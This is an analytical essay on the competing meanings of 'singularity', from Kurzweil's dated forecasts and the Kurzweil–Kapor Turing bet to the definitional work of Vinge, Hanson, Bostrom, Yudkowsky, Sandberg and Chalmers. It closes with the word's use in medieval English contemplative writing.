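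Kurzweil calls only the last of these a singularity, because he thinks the machines of the early 2030s will not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machines that match the whole human race would not transform society if machines that exceed it a billion times would. The choice of threshold has a large effect on the date, because raising it a thousandfold adds ten doublings, or ten years if computing power per dollar doubles annually.

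The last step also requires much faster growth than Kurzweil reports. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between 2032 and 2045, computing power per dollar has to double about thirty times, or about every five months. Even starting from 10²⁹, the top of his range for a year's production in the early 2030s, it would have to double every eight months. But in the 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil puts the doubling time at about a year and says that a billionfold gain takes thirty years. At that steady pace, the threshold would be reached in the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, as in step 3.

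Kurzweil's own later figures show computing power per dollar growing more slowly than his 2001 formula implies. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book appeared. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the 2024 book. His 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

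On the formula, a shortfall by a factor of twenty amounts to a delay of only about four years, because the curve should have passed 11,200 in 2019. Kurzweil concludes that "we have kept on schedule". This is roughly true of the level of computing power so far, but much less true of the growth rate, on which the rest of the schedule depends. With a doubling every sixteen months, thirty doublings take forty years.

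Kurzweil's forecast also depended on software, which he expected to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted a detailed understanding of how all the brain's regions work within two decades. AI Impacts points out that his argument shows this understanding growing quickly in some sense, but does not show that it will be ready when the hardware is. Two decades later, neuroscientists do not have that understanding, but AI developers have built very capable systems by training large neural networks on text and other data. Kurzweil was therefore wrong about the main route to the software but closer to right about how capable AI would be by now.

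### No singularity in the curve

Neither an exponential nor a double exponential has a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil acknowledges this in the 2005 book, writing that growth rates will remain finite but become so extreme that the changes "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". He adds that they will appear this way to "unenhanced biological humanity". People who have merged with their technology would keep up and notice no rupture. In 2024 he called the word a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a change with our current intelligence.

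*The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay by Kevin Kelly on The Technium, argues against the idea that the growth will appear to turn vertical at some special time. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks flat for most of its length and nearly vertical at the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. A quantity that doubles every year stays below 5 percent of its final value until about 4.3 years before the end of the chart, whether the chart covers 20 years or 200. Kelly concludes that the singularity "has always been near" and always will be.

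Kurzweil calls the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". In 2005 he wrote that we were beginning to reach it, and in 2024 that we had entered "the sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. A good objection is that a pure exponential has no such part, because every stretch of it has the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled.

Kurzweil could reasonably reply that human abilities stay the same however the chart is scaled. A scientist who can read ten papers a week can keep up with a field that publishes five, but not with one that publishes five million. The singularity could be the time when the curve crosses some fixed human limit. But the date would then come from the limit rather than the curve's shape, and Kurzweil would have to say which limit he means.

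One of Kurzweil's examples seems to imply that progress will become infinite, but only because its rounded numbers happen to fit a different law from his own. He says that the world will make twenty years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same amount again in the next seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, extends this pattern of shrinking periods and says that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If each period were half the last, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's actual rule, that the rate doubles every decade, gives periods of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit.

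### The milestones and Modis's objection

Kurzweil supports the law with a second kind of graph, "Countdown to Singularity". For each major event, it plots the time until the next event against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall near a straight line, from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

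Suppose that major events happened 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago, and so on. Each gap is half as long as the one before, and the points lie on a straight line. Infinitely many such gaps fit before the present, so the pattern has a finite-time singularity at whatever date is chosen as the present. The Technium reports that the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the right and found that the singularity fell at about the time he was writing.

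A line like this can also come from the way people choose milestones. We tend to count the telephone, the computer and the personal computer as separate events, but a hundred thousand years of improving stone tools as one. Someone who picks events this way will see acceleration even if the rate of change was constant.

Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on which events he chose. He plots fifteen lists of events, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finds the same trend with more scatter. He also cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who grouped the events on these lists into 28 clusters, which also fall along the line.

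This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil tuned the list himself. But it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share, since they lived in the same period and knew recent events in the most detail. The lists also aren't fully independent of the analysis, because Modis compiled two of the fifteen.

Kelly claims that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, he would have found the singularity happening then. That is true only if Franklin had made his own list of events with the same habits. If he had used the modern lists and stopped at 1800, the gaps between events would not have shrunk to nothing as they approached his own day, and the line would have bent. Lists compiled in earlier centuries would be a useful test. If they also show events crowding together just before the compiler's own time, the acceleration is at least partly an effect of how people remember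 history.

Kurzweil uses Modis's clusters in his defence, but Modis rejects the conclusion Kurzweil draws from them. Modis says that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and prefers the logistic function, an S-curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. He argues that a quantity that has reached the "knee" will grow by only another factor of about 100. That is fewer than seven doublings, or about nine years at one doubling every sixteen months.

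Kurzweil accepts that single methods follow S-curves (step 4) but denies that the series of methods as a whole does. He grants that rabbits in a new habitat stop multiplying when food and space run out. But he says technology draws on its own growing power and on human ingenuity, and he doesn't expect it to approach physical limits this century. Computing has moved from one method to the next four times, which gives him some support but doesn't show that the next change will arrive on time. In 2001 he expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Computing has continued to get cheaper, though more slowly than he projected, which fits neither an early levelling off nor the accelerating curve very well.

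### What is supposed to happen in 2045

Even if the curves are right, Kurzweil has described the event in several ways.

| Where | What the singularity is | What changes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | Change so fast and deep that human life is "irreversibly transformed" | Human life | None |
| *A singularity q + a*, 2005 | Progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow | People's ability to keep up | None |
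| The same, for the year 2045 | New machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today | Machines | Calculations per second |
| *The Singularity is Nearer*, 2024 | People merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power of their brains | People | Calculations per second |

Kurzweil's 2005 book said the merger would culminate in the singularity, but by 2024 he was defining the singularity as the merger. In interviews, the predicted gain in intelligence varies. In IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), he predicts that the intelligence of "our human machine civilization" will expand a billionfold by 2045. In *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, people multiply their own "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with machines. The figure is "many millions fold" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* and a millionfold in PC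 Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. He told Fortune that the singularity would come when technology was advancing too rapidly for "strictly biological" people to comprehend.

On Kurzweil's figures, the millionfold gain he described in 2024 would fall short of the billionfold threshold he set in 2005, even if everyone on Earth merged with AI. If one brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a person with a millionfold gain performs 10²². Ten billion such people perform 10³², a thousandth of the 10³⁵ that his 2005 calculation requires.

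The opposite could also happen. In 2045, companies might build new computers that together perform 10³⁵ calculations per second and are as capable as Kurzweil hopes. The computers might sit in data centres, and people might consult them through screens because brain implants had turned out to be dangerous. The billionfold forecast would then be correct, but the merger would not have happened.

Or suppose that ten thousand rich people have implants that multiply their computing power a million times, while everyone else lives much as before. The merger has happened for them, but Kurzweil writes that "we" will merge, without saying how many people that must include. Together they can perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, which only equals the total for all human brains today. A judge would also struggle to decide whether human life as a whole had been transformed.

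The word "irreversibly" makes the first definition even harder to apply. Nobody in 2045 could be sure that a change was irreversible, because that depends on what happens afterwards. The definition also sets no threshold, so it may cover past changes such as farming and writing.

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, which adds another possible date for the singularity. In 2005 he wrote that the singularity "will begin with the fifth epoch", in which people merge with their technology. In 2024 he wrote that passing the Turing test, which he expects in 2029, "will bring us to the Fifth Epoch". Together, these statements could put the start of the singularity in 2029 rather than 2045. This may just be loose writing, but it would let a sympathetic reader count a machine passing the test in 2029 as the start of the singularity.

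Vinge thought that people could say almost nothing about what comes after the singularity. Kurzweil argued that we can draw conclusions about life after it, just as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole without visiting one. But physicists rely on a theory of gravity that they have tested many times outside black holes, and Kurzweil has no comparable theory of how superhuman minds behave. In 2024 he was more cautious and wrote that "we cannot say with confidence" what life will be like afterwards.

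### The bet on 2029

The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether a machine can pass as human in a text conversation. Turing did not specify the details. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass by 2029, and in 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against him.

They made the bet through Long Bets, which Wired describes as a project of Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly to make forecasters accountable by recording their wagers in public. In *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor predicts that by 2029 no computer "will have passed the Turing Test". The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

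The two men agreed on detailed rules, which Kurzweil published as *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one machine and three people, for two hours each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine must rank at least as high as two of the three people. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the rules as saying that a session consists of at least three trials, each ending in a vote, and that a committee uses "its best judgment" on some matters.

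This forecast has an event, a threshold, a date and a judge. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and did not claim the bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. He deserves credit for turning down a result in his own favour, though the detailed rules also made it harder to accept.

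Kapor cannot win before the end of 2029. In September 2025 the outcome was still open, and the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass under the bet's rules in time. Traders on Manifold have put Kurzweil's chance of winning as low as 60 percent. Manifold's question is stricter in one way, because it requires the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, to announce that he has won. Even if a machine could pass, Kurzweil would not win unless somebody organised the trials.

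A machine could also pass the test and win Kurzweil the bet even if two of his other forecasts for 2029 failed. The test covers only text, and Kurzweil notes that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was not human. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has said more than once that AI will match people at every kind of task by 2029. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he predicts that scientists will have finished reverse engineering the brain by then.

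### Grading the earlier predictions

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his predictions for dates still ahead. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports that he claims 86 percent accuracy for 147 predictions made since the 1990s. He graded them himself, counting 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct".

Others have graded Kurzweil's forecasts much more harshly. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book into separate statements and had volunteers grade them on a five-step scale from true to false. They rated fewer than half of the statements about 2009 as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, volunteers rated more than half of the statements as plainly false.

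Much of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers probably comes from the wording. One of his forecasts was that "by 2009, computers will disappear", with displays written directly onto our retinas. A strict grader would mark the first part false because laptops were still common in 2009. A generous one would say he meant that computers would become small and built into other things, and would point to the chips in phones and cars. The two graders would disagree only about what "disappear" means. The second part is much clearer, and both should mark it false because few people had such a display in 2009.

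Disagreement between graders can therefore serve as a rough measure of vagueness. If ten people grade a statement as true or false and split nine to one, 9 of the 45 pairs of graders disagree. If they split five to five, 25 pairs do. Some of the disagreement may come from ignorance, since one grader may not know that a product existed. To separate ignorance from vagueness, the organiser can give everyone the same facts and ask them to grade again. The remaining disagreement comes mostly from the wording, or from differences in how lenient the graders are.

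A forecaster's percentage of correct predictions also depends on how hard they were. Someone who predicts that in ten years computers will be faster and cheaper, have more memory and be more widely owned can add several correct answers without much insight. A score is more informative when compared with another set of predictions on the same questions, such as one that assumes every trend continues. Neither Kurzweil's 86 percent nor a harsher grade includes that comparison. Both also cover forecasts made ten or twenty years ahead, mostly about particular products and habits, so they are weak evidence about a transformation predicted forty years ahead.

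## Attempts to separate the technological meanings, 1998 to 2013

Kurzweil's singularity is a date on a curve, and Vinge's is a limit on what people can foresee, so one could occur without the other. Some futurists had noticed this kind of ambiguity before Kurzweil published his date. Between 1998 and 2013, several of them tried to clarify the word's meaning, and a few stopped using it.

### The 1998 exchange

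In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single idea properly. So in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment only on Vinge's version, and thirteen did. Eight of those thirteen also appear in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, a chapter in an anthology on human enhancement.

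One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found three separate claims in the word:

- **Verticality:** technology will at some point develop extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** people will create minds greater than their own.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can know in advance what happens after a certain point.

Vinge seemed to believe that technology would take off, that superintelligence would arrive, and that people could not predict the results, but Bostrom couldn't tell which of these claims belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true but people had predicted the results quite well, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling. It matters more for a forecast, because the same facts would make Vinge wrong on the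 first answer and right on the second.

Bostrom wanted to leave Unpredictability out of the definition. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He also thought some predictions were possible. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected it to have its builders' values unless they made a serious mistake, so we could learn a lot about the later world by working out who would build it and what they would want. He added that we might predict a future without being able to imagine it. Someone could know that superhuman minds would fill the universe with pleasure and still have no idea how that pleasure would feel.

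Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison between people trying to understand superhuman minds and goldfish trying to understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have general language and several sciences of the mind, so they should be able to understand the general nature of many minds more capable than theirs. He saw the future as an ordinary "fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, rather than as an opaque wall.

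Hanson also doubted that self-improvement would keep accelerating. In a simple model, an engineer, human or machine, repeatedly makes itself 1 percent smarter. If every improvement is equally hard and the first takes a year, each takes slightly less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into 101 years. But Hanson pointed out that engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first. If each improvement is 2 percent harder than the last, it takes about 1 percent longer despite the engineer's extra intelligence, and progress slows. As evidence, he noted that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up the improvement of chips.

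Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". An election is partly predictable if we can give one candidate a better chance than the other. By the same standard, the future after the singularity is completely unpredictable only if we have to treat every possibility as equally likely. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to treat them that way, because we can already exclude some. Physics gives strong reasons to think that no mind can send signals faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution on any ordinary or quantum computer.

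These examples refute the claim that people can predict nothing, but they concern only what superhuman minds will be unable to do. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about the social, political and economic institutions of such a world, which is what most people would want to know.

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected what he called a "Surge" rather than a Singularity. He accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that everything would then change within days or weeks. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved.

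It is hard to say how far this differs from Vinge's view. More allowed that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Vinge thought a hard takeoff more likely but accepted that a soft takeoff lasting decades was possible. If superhuman minds transformed the world over thirty years, More could call it a surge and Vinge could call it a slow singularity. They would need to agree on how fast the change must be to count as a singularity before an observation could favour either view.

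Vinge replied to every commentator and reduced his concept to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. This partly answers Bostrom's question, because a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen without extremely fast progress but would still involve some loss of understanding.

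Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson about "unknowable". He considered the milder wording still very credible, but he still intuitively favoured the strong version. He also agreed with another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite. Hanson wrote on the Extropians' email list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally.

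The milder wording, "qualitatively less understandable", is easier to defend but harder to test. Few people today understand in any detail how a modern processor works, and a clockmaker of 1750 would probably have found one less understandable than any machine of his own day. Vinge would need to explain why the processor doesn't already fit the description.

People on the list also disagreed about what kind of question they were asking. According to Hanson (1998), *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Vinge's account was correct but too abstract, and that debate required a specific model with "challengeable assumptions". In another message in the thread, Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it, and that he himself was asking about "Earth's Singularity".

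On this view, "the singularity" refers to an event in the world, as "the next large earthquake in Tokyo" does, and people can discover facts about that event regardless of what anyone has written about it. But people can identify a future earthquake because they roughly agree on what an earthquake is. Hanson had chosen to discuss Vinge's concept because people had no such agreement about the singularity in general, which he called an elephant "that becomes all things to all people".

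### Yudkowsky's three schools

Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools of thought. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new inventions fairly precisely |
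| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind requires being at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds smarter than any human will use their intelligence to create still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence surges far past the human level before reaching physical limits |

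Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in the first school, Vinge in the second, and Good and himself in the third. He argued that the schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims tend to conflict. People can consistently believe that change is speeding up, that it will produce greater minds, and that those minds will speed it up further. Contradictions tend to arise when they also claim precise dates, absolute unpredictability and runaway growth in intelligence.

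Smooth curves are incompatible with a prediction horizon for the years after superhuman minds arrive. A curve gives a value for each of those years, whereas the strong Event Horizon claim rules out any forecast for them. The two ideas can still be combined when estimating the date of arrival. Vinge used hardware trends to estimate when superhuman minds would appear, then said that people could not see further. Kurzweil continues his curves past that point. On his 2005 schedule, computers match the whole human race more than ten years before the singularity, so greater minds could be influencing progress throughout that time.

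Smooth curves also conflict with an intelligence explosion, because the people who produced the trend would no longer be in charge of it. Suppose engineers double computing power every year until machines take over the design work. If the old curve continues, a thousandfold gain takes ten years. If the machines' first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the same gain takes less than two years. A forecast that extended the old curve would then be more than eight years off, even if the curve had fitted perfectly for a century.

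The Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion conflict, though Yudkowsky gives no example of this. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim is that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves until they are far beyond us. But if their behaviour is absolutely unpredictable, as the strong Event Horizon claim holds, we can't know that they will. They might stop after the first improvement, or lose interest in the work.

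Absolute unpredictability has the weakest support of the three strong claims. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue. But a much weaker player could still predict that Deep Blue would win, and the result of a contest with a superhuman mind would matter more than the moves.

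The strong claim about intelligence explosions comes closest to containing a threshold, because it compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. The threshold is an average of one further improvement triggered by each improvement. At 0.9, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and the process dies out. At 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains about 117 improvements. But to use this threshold, researchers would have to decide what counts as one improvement of "similar magnitude", and whether to attribute it to a machine or its human colleagues.

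Claims are easier to sort into schools than people are. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, the podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2012) argues that Vinge belongs equally to the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools. This is reasonable, since Vinge's 1993 paper predicts both runaway growth in intelligence and a point beyond which the future can't be foreseen. Danaylov's list also shows how easily a collection of meanings can grow without getting clearer. It includes an 1847 warning about a mechanical calculator, and for the seventeenth definition he invites readers to supply their own.

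### Nine meanings, sorted by what anyone could observe

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the longest serious attempt to sort the word's meanings. When he took part in the 1998 exchange, he distinguished three kinds of singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine. The table puts these nine roughly in order of how easily anyone could observe them.

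| Meaning | What happens | When anyone could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Now, from records of a chosen quantity |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the development of still better ones | Now, if researchers can separate the effect of tools from that of money and staff |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than humans exist | On arrival, by testing them against people |
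| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | While it happens, by comparing successive systems |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both rewards and instability until a crisis | During the crisis, though it might look like an ordinary crash |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Afterwards, once the slowdown has lasted |
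| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | Afterwards, by checking old predictions |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation appears | Only once someone has defined the new form |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite | Never directly, since nobody can measure an infinite rate |

Existing records may not settle much. They can show, for example, that computing power per dollar has grown exponentially, but if exponential growth is enough for a singularity, the singularity has been under way for many decades. Anyone who thinks it still lies ahead has to say what growth rate would count.

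The inflexion point has an exact definition but is very hard to recognise when it happens. Sandberg models it with a logistic equation, dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where X is knowledge, r sets the speed of growth and K is the most that anyone could ever know. The singularity comes when X reaches half of K, which is when growth is fastest. But people living at that moment don't know K, and a slowdown might be only a pause caused by a war or a recession.

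The phase transition meaning is vague in a more basic way. Sandberg's examples include the appearance of multicellular life, when separate cells became parts of a larger organism. He says that without a detailed model of the parts, the transition is "undefined". Online networks, global trade and the United Nations have tied people into larger systems, and a believer could call any of them the start of the transition. Sandberg names the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin among those who held this version, so the list of technological meanings includes at least one religious thinker.

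He also includes a model in which superintelligence arrives without acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant, and machine intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If people are at 100 and machines start at 20 and gain 4 a year, the machines catch up after 20 years and pass us the year after. Someone watching only for accelerating growth would miss this. Conversely, computers could become cheaper at an exponential rate for another century without producing a mind greater than ours.

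A forecaster who has chosen one of the nine meanings still has a scope and a timescale to choose. Sandberg notes that a singularity might be global, or local to one system or a small group. It might also unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Nine meanings, two scopes and four timescales give 72 combinations, although some make little sense.

The nine meanings also overlap. Sandberg groups the most common uses into accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and credits Bostrom's 1998 comment with the original grouping. Yudkowsky's grouping is similar, but Bostrom's superintelligence category requires only that people create a greater mind. If that mind never designed a successor, Bostrom's claim would still be true, but Yudkowsky's would not.

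### Chalmers's premises

Sorting definitions does not show that any of the events they describe will happen. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that many definitions lacked separate premises and conclusions. His example was the inflexion point, the time of fastest progress. We can call that time "the singularity", but the name gives us no reason to expect anything else to follow.

David Chalmers supplied premises in his 2010 analysis of Good's idea. He uses "AI" for machines of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

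1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long if no defeater stops it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

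Chalmers defends each premise separately, according to the LessWrong forum's entry on the singularity. Either of two arguments could support premise 1. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second is that the brain is a physical system that a computer could eventually emulate. Premise 2 requires people to create AI by a method they can extend to produce something more intelligent. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children just by getting better at reproducing. An emulated brain might be equally hard to improve, so the emulation argument could support premise 1 but not premise 2.

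Critics can now say where they disagree. Someone who believes human thought depends on something no computer can reproduce rejects premise 1. Max More accepted human-level AI but doubted that much greater intelligence would follow quickly. He could accept all three premises if he expected it to take decades, but would have to reject premise 2 or 3 if he expected it to take centuries. Hanson's point that easy improvements come first is a reason to doubt premise 3.

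Kurzweil's 2005 book is titled "The Singularity Is Near". A person who replies "No, it isn't" might doubt that machines can think, that progress will speed up, that people and machines will merge, or that 2045 is near. A defender can't tell which from the reply, and so can end up answering an objection that nobody made.

Stating the premises separately can also reveal a disagreement between people who seem to agree. Suppose Ana gives premise 1 a 90 percent chance, premise 2 an 80 percent chance if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 a 50 percent chance if both are true. Ben's corresponding estimates are 40, 95 and 95 percent. Both put the chance that all three premises are true at about 36 percent, but Ana mostly doubts that greater minds can keep improving, while Ben mostly doubts that anyone will build a human-level machine. If someone did build one, Ben's estimate should rise to about 90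 percent, but Ana's only to 40.

The argument is narrower than most uses of the word "singularity". Its premises include neither exponential growth nor an unpredictable future. Premise 3 would hold even if AI++ arrived forty years after AI+, although few people would call that an explosion. The comparison with a mouse conveys the size of the gap well but is a poor test, because no existing scale measures both the gap between a mouse and a person and the gap between a person and a machine.

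### Dropping the word

Sandberg reports that some critics wanted to avoid the word "singularity" altogether, partly because people confused its meanings. He also regrets that some people assumed a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so dismissed the whole subject as physically impossible.

Bostrom, who had tried to separate the word's meanings in 1998, dropped it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He complained that people had used it confusedly in many different senses, and that it had taken on connotations of technological utopia. Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

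The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had changed its name the year before. Goertzel (2015), in a review of Bostrom's book, calls it the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "formerly Singularity Institute for AI". The institute explained that it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University in December 2012, and had agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations. The change is therefore weak evidence that its researchers had found the word unusable, though the new name did describe their work better. The institute had already defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which leaves out both Kurzweil's curves of accelerating progress and Vinge's limit on predicting the future.

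Other futurists continued to combine the meanings. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists inherent unpredictability as the fourth element of its definition. It argues that people can reasonably expect profound changes even if they can't say what new ideas superintelligent beings will have. This is sensible, but it again raises Bostrom's 1998 question of whether a singularity has happened if one of its elements is missing.

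Bostrom's preferred terms remove much of the ambiguity but leave a lot of vagueness. In a passage that Danaylov quotes, Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Suppose a machine beats the best human by a wide margin in forty fields, wins narrowly in five, and loses in five. Two judges could agree on all fifty results and still disagree about whether the machine was a superintelligence, because "much" and "practically every" have no sharp boundary.

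A forecaster could settle such cases in advance by naming fifty tests and predicting that a single machine will beat the best human on all of them by 2040. The prediction would be clearly true or false, but its relevance to an intelligence explosion would depend on the tests. If none of them involved designing a better AI system, a machine could pass all fifty without being able to start such an explosion.

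## Singleness and union with God in contemplative writing

Futurists took "singularity" from mathematics, but English writers on prayer were already using "singular" in the fourteenth century. One used it to describe a way of life, and another a kind of love. In some English translations of the Muslim thinker Ibn Arabi, "singularity" refers to the rank of one prophet. All three authors also wrote about oneness with God, mostly using other words for it.

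### The third of four degrees

*The Cloud of Unknowing* is an anonymous English guide to contemplative prayer, written as a letter to a "ghostly" (spiritual) friend. It begins with four degrees of Christian life, called common, special, singular and perfect. Richard Methley, a Carthusian monk who translated the book into Latin in the fifteenth century, assigned laypeople to the common degree, clergy and members of religious orders to the special, and solitaries such as hermits to the singular. METS's *The Cloud of Unknowing*, an edition in a series of Middle English texts, quotes his explanation, and its editor adds that "singular" can refer to physical or spiritual solitude.

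A person can begin and end the first three degrees in this life. The perfect degree can begin on earth, with God's grace, but it continues forever in heaven. The singular life is therefore a stage on the way to the perfect one. The author's friend has already reached the singular life, and the author is teaching him to go further.

This ranking may be the author's own. He says he made it in his "boisterous beholding" (rough and unskilled reflection). *The Way and the Means According to the Cloud*, an article on the book, suggests that he did not take it from any authority. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how medieval Christians in general used the word.

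The prayer requires the contemplative to put aside every thought and image, even good thoughts about God's kindness, and to reach toward God with love alone. The author uses a different word for the result, "oned", which means joined or made one. It appears in the book's full title, which CCEL's *Cloud of Unknowing study* gives as including the phrase "in the Which a Soul is Oned with God". The author also describes the bond as "ghostly onehead and accordance of will", or spiritual oneness and agreement of wills, in a passage that McCann (1924) placed at the front of his edition, *The Cloud of Unknowing and other Treatises*.

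Someone can have either the singular life or this oneness without the other. A hermit might live alone for forty years and never experience union, and someone who doesn't live the singular life might still experience it. METS finds hints throughout the book that its highest prayer is open to everyone, although the author officially restricts it to a small group.

"Singular" could also be a reproach. In the twelfth century, the abbot Bernard of Clairvaux listed singularity as the fifth of twelve steps of pride, the fault of a monk who wants to seem better than the others. Brandolino (2013), in *God's Gluttons*, finds both encouragement and anxiety in English books from around 1400 about lay Christians who took up "more singular forms of devotion". Neighbours could see that someone was living differently and disapprove of it, but they could not see whether her soul was one with God.

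### Rolle's love without a peer

The Yorkshire hermit Richard Rolle, who died in 1349, applied the word to love. In a guide for a recluse named Margaret Kirkby, which Geraldine Hodgson put into modern English in Rolle (1910), *The Form of Perfect Living and Other Prose Treatises*, he describes three degrees:

- Love is insuperable when nothing contrary to the love of God can overcome it, in ease or anguish, health or sickness.
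- Love is inseparable when the lover's thoughts never leave Jesus, except during sleep.
- Love is singular when the lover finds comfort and joy in Jesus alone.

Rolle calls the third degree singular because "it has no peer". He says the lover feels it as a fire in the soul, as plainly as a finger feels a flame, though the fire is delightful. Thought turns into song, and death seems sweeter than honey. Many people reach the first degree, very few the second and scarcely any the third. He compares these three groups to the stars, the moon and the sun.

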